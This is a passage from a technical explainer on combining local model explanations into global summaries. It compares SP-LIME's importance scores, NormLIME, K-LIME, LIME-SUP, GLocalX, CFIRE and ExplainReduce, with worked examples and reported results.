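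Accuracy on the outside web pages improved more with submodular pick than with random pick. Workers removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random pick. The extra deletions probably explain much of the difference in accuracy, since submodular pick favours explanations with new words and so gives workers more to delete. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three workers could repair a classifier in about 11 minutes.

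The workers never saw the web pages, so they could not have tuned the classifier to those pages. But the task suited people without training, because anyone can see that "Host" has nothing to do with religion. Judging whether a blood measurement should affect a diagnosis takes much more knowledge.

### Why "the" can rank above "hockey"

The importance scores that SP-LIME uses to pick instances also rank features for the whole model. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, found that this ranking is poor for text because it favours common words. Suppose "the" has a coefficient of 0.01 in 400 explanations and "hockey" has 0.5 in four. The importance of "the" is √(400 × 0.01) = 2, while that of "hockey" is √(4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.41.

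Much of the score for "the" may be sampling noise. Positive and negative errors cancel in an ordinary average, but not if the signs of LIME's coefficients are removed first. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) makes the same criticism of adding up local scores. Yet Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) note in *Summarize with Caution* that many popular tools offer "makeshift" global scores by averaging absolute local ones, although local methods were not designed for this.

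Van der Linden and colleagues tried two other scores. One is the average absolute coefficient over the explanations that include the word, which gives 0.01 for "the" and 0.5 for "hockey". The other keeps SP-LIME's score but multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how evenly the word's importance is spread over the classes. If p_c is the share of the word's importance that comes from class c, the spread is the entropy

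H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

A word that matters for only one class has an entropy of zero and keeps its full score, and the word whose importance is spread most evenly across the classes gets a score of zero.

To compare the rankings, they removed words from each test document in order of global importance and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. SP-LIME's ranking did only slightly better than removing words at random, and both alternatives did clearly better than SP-LIME's. The average worked slightly better for classifying sentences as positive or negative, and the entropy-based score worked better for sorting newsgroup posts into 20 classes. With many classes, an average penalises a word like "hockey" whenever it appears in posts about something else.

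The test somewhat favours the average because it measures which word has the largest effect in a given document, which doesn't depend on how often the word appears in other documents. Frequency does matter to a user who wants to know what drives most of the model's predictions. The average is also sensitive to noise, since a word that occurs only once, with a large, noisy coefficient, ranks at the top.

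### NormLIME

Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2019), in *NormLime*, weight each coefficient by its share of the explanation it comes from. For feature i, the score is the average of

|w_i| × |w_i| / Σ_k |w_k|

over the explanations that use the feature. A coefficient of 0.4 contributes 0.32 if the explanation's absolute coefficients sum to 0.5, but only 0.08 if they sum to 2. NormLIME therefore favours features that dominate an explanation. Despite the name, it does not put all explanations on the same scale, since doubling every coefficient in one of them also doubles its contributions. Averaging only over instances that the model assigns to one class gives a separate summary for that class.

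Ahern and colleagues used this version to summarise how a network recognises each handwritten digit. They asked people to choose the picture that best highlighted the pixels distinguishing a digit from the other nine. In 83 completed surveys, NormLIME received 939 votes, LIME 438, and two gradient-based methods 151 and 132. The respondents judged which pixels distinguish the digits, but the network may use other pixels. The LIME baseline differed slightly from SP-LIME because it squared the coefficients before adding them.

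In a second test, the team removed the lowest-ranked pixels from all the images and trained a new network on what was left. Removing half the pixels caused no loss of accuracy with either NormLIME's or SHAP's ranking. With 60% or more removed, SHAP and LIME did better than NormLIME. When the team ranked the outputs of one of the network's inner layers instead of pixels, NormLIME did best. Retraining shows whether the remaining inputs contain enough information to recognise the digits, which is not quite the same as whether the original network relied on them.

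### Lost signs and image patches

Averages also hide effects that change direction. For example, the slopes of f(x) = x² at 2 and −2 are 4 and −4, which average to zero, as if x did not matter. Averaging absolute values shows that x matters, but not whether raising it increases or decreases the output. Neither kind of average shows that the effect of "not" in a review depends on the next word. Plotting all the coefficients of a feature, or averaging the positive and negative ones separately, would at least show that both signs occur.

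Images pose a more basic problem, because each column of W must mean the same thing in every row, and the twelfth superpixel may be a dog's ear in one photograph and a piece of sky in another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested describing superpixels by properties comparable across images, such as colour histograms, but left this to future work. NormLIME avoids the problem by using single pixels as features in images of small, similarly positioned digits, whereas a pixel's position has no consistent meaning across ordinary photographs.

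### One linear model for each region

Another approach is to divide the data into regions and fit one surrogate to each. K-LIME, developed at the software company H2O, uses K-means to group similar rows into clusters, then fits a linear model to the black box's predictions in each cluster. It chooses the number of clusters that gives the best overall R².

K-means doesn't use the black box, so its boundaries may not fall where the model's behaviour changes. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)*, use a decision tree instead. Their method fits a linear model to all the rows, then finds the split that most improves the fit when each side has its own linear model. It repeats this within each part and stops when a linear model fits well enough or the tree reaches a set depth. A second version splits the data where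 the black box's slopes change.

They tested both on 50,000 artificial rows, half of which they used to train the black box. The log-odds of the outcome were

−1 + 0.5x₁ + 1.5 max(0, x₂ − 1) − 0.5x₃² + 0.5x₄(x₅ + x₆)

A single linear model had an R² of only 0.27. The tree first split on x₃ near zero, separating the rows where x₃ raises the output from those where it lowers it. It then split on x₄, which changes the effects of x₅ and x₆, and finally on x₂, which has no effect below 1. It never split on x₁, whose effect is the same everywhere. With eight regions, R² rose to 0.83.

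The table compares R² on held-out data with that of the best of three versions of K-LIME, using the same number of regions. The other two datasets come from a bank.

| Data | K-LIME | LIME-SUP, split by outputs | LIME-SUP, split by slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Loan defaults | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Mortgages | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The artificial data had no clusters for K-means to find, which favored LIME-SUP, but the gap was similar on the loan default data. On the mortgage data, almost any division into eight regions would be adequate.

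Both methods use the black box's predictions for real rows instead of LIME's perturbed samples. They share with LIME only the idea of fitting simple models locally, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the combined regions form a global surrogate. The tree's practical advantage is that a reader can see which condition puts a person in which region. But two nearly identical people on either side of a boundary can get quite different coefficients, as with LIME's value ranges.

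### Merging rules

Local rules are easier to combine than coefficients because each one states where it applies. GLocalX, which Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021) introduced in *GLocalX*, starts with a LORE rule for each of many instances. It repeatedly takes the two most similar sets of rules, meaning those that apply to the most similar sets of rows, and merges them in two ways:

- If two rules give the same decision, it widens their shared conditions to cover both and drops any condition that only one of them has. "Age 50 or over and office clerk: deny" and "age 40 or over: deny" become "age 40 or over: deny".
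- If two rules give different decisions, it keeps the more accurate one and narrows the other to reduce the overlap.

GLocalX accepts a merge only if a score that rewards accuracy and short rules does not get worse. At the end, it discards the least accurate rules.

The narrowing step can remove far more than the overlap. In one of the paper's examples, the stronger rule denies loans of at least 10,000 to unemployed people aged 25 or over, and the weaker rule approves loans of more than 8,000 to managers aged 20 or over. After the merge, the weaker rule covers only managers aged 20 to 25 who ask for 8,000 to 10,000. It no longer covers a 40-year-old manager who asks for 20,000, although the stronger rule never applied to her.

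For a random forest trained on COMPAS data, GLocalX reduced 1,515 local rules to six, which agreed with the forest on 86% of the test cases. However, three of the six rules are redundant because each only adds conditions to another rule with the same outcome. The outcomes also look reversed. The rules classify men under 45 with at least four prior offences as "non-recidivous", while a short time in prison predicts reoffending. Yet the same paper reports that people covered by the "recidivous" rules averaged 9.9 prior offences, compared with 2.8 for the others.

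*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) builds global rules from feature scores such as LIME's. It lists the important features for each instance and looks for combinations that occur often. If every explanation that contains features b, d and e also contains feature a, it keeps only the combination of all four, which greatly shortens the list without losing information. It then draws boxes around instances of the same predicted class, using only the features in each combination. Finally, it greedily selects a small set of boxes that covers the data.

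Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 14 datasets, with 50 similarly accurate models for each, because equally good models can make the same prediction for different reasons. CFIRE found suitable rules for nearly all of the 700 models, whereas the simple procedure in the Anchors paper for selecting a fixed number of rules often left some classes without any. CFIRE's boxes extend no further than the instances they were drawn around. This avoids unsupported claims about other inputs, but a new input may fall outside every box.

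### Comparison with a surrogate trained on all the data

A user could skip the local explanations and fit one simple model to the black box's predictions. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) argues that such a model may lose subtleties that matter for checking the black box, while combined local explanations could keep them. The evidence for this advantage is mixed.

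Setzu and colleagues compared GLocalX with trees trained directly on the black box's predictions for eight combinations of dataset and model. A full-sized tree matched the black box better in seven of them, by up to six percentage points, but it had between 76 and 2,956 rules, while GLocalX had between 2 and 26. A tree limited to four levels, which is a fairer comparison, had 24 to 30 rules by the paper's count. It matched the black box better than GLocalX in four cases and worse in the other four. GLocalX therefore gives shorter summaries but not consistently more faithful ones. Merging the local rules did help, since using all of them unmerged was less faithful than GLocalX in every case.

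*ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) keeps a few local models and discards the rest. Like SP-LIME, it picks greedily and has a 1 − 1/e guarantee, but it looks for models that together have a low average error and give as many instances as possible at least one model whose error is within a set limit. On most of 12 datasets, about five models predicted the black box's outputs on new data as well as the full set of 500 did, and sometimes better, so many local explanations must be nearly interchangeable.

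The share of instances with at least one accurate model can be misleading, because finding the accurate one requires knowing the black box's output. For new data, Seppäläinen and colleagues used the model assigned to the nearest training instance. With this method, a single linear model for the whole census income dataset had a lower error than even the full sets of local linear explanations, although it was accurate enough for only about 60% of the training instances. Some local model usually fitted well, but choosing by the nearest instance did not reliably find it.

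A global surrogate also takes far fewer queries. For the census data, Setzu and colleagues' trees needed one black-box prediction for each of 6,837 rows. Producing the LORE rules that GLocalX merges, one for every row, could take up to 68 million queries at the original LORE settings.
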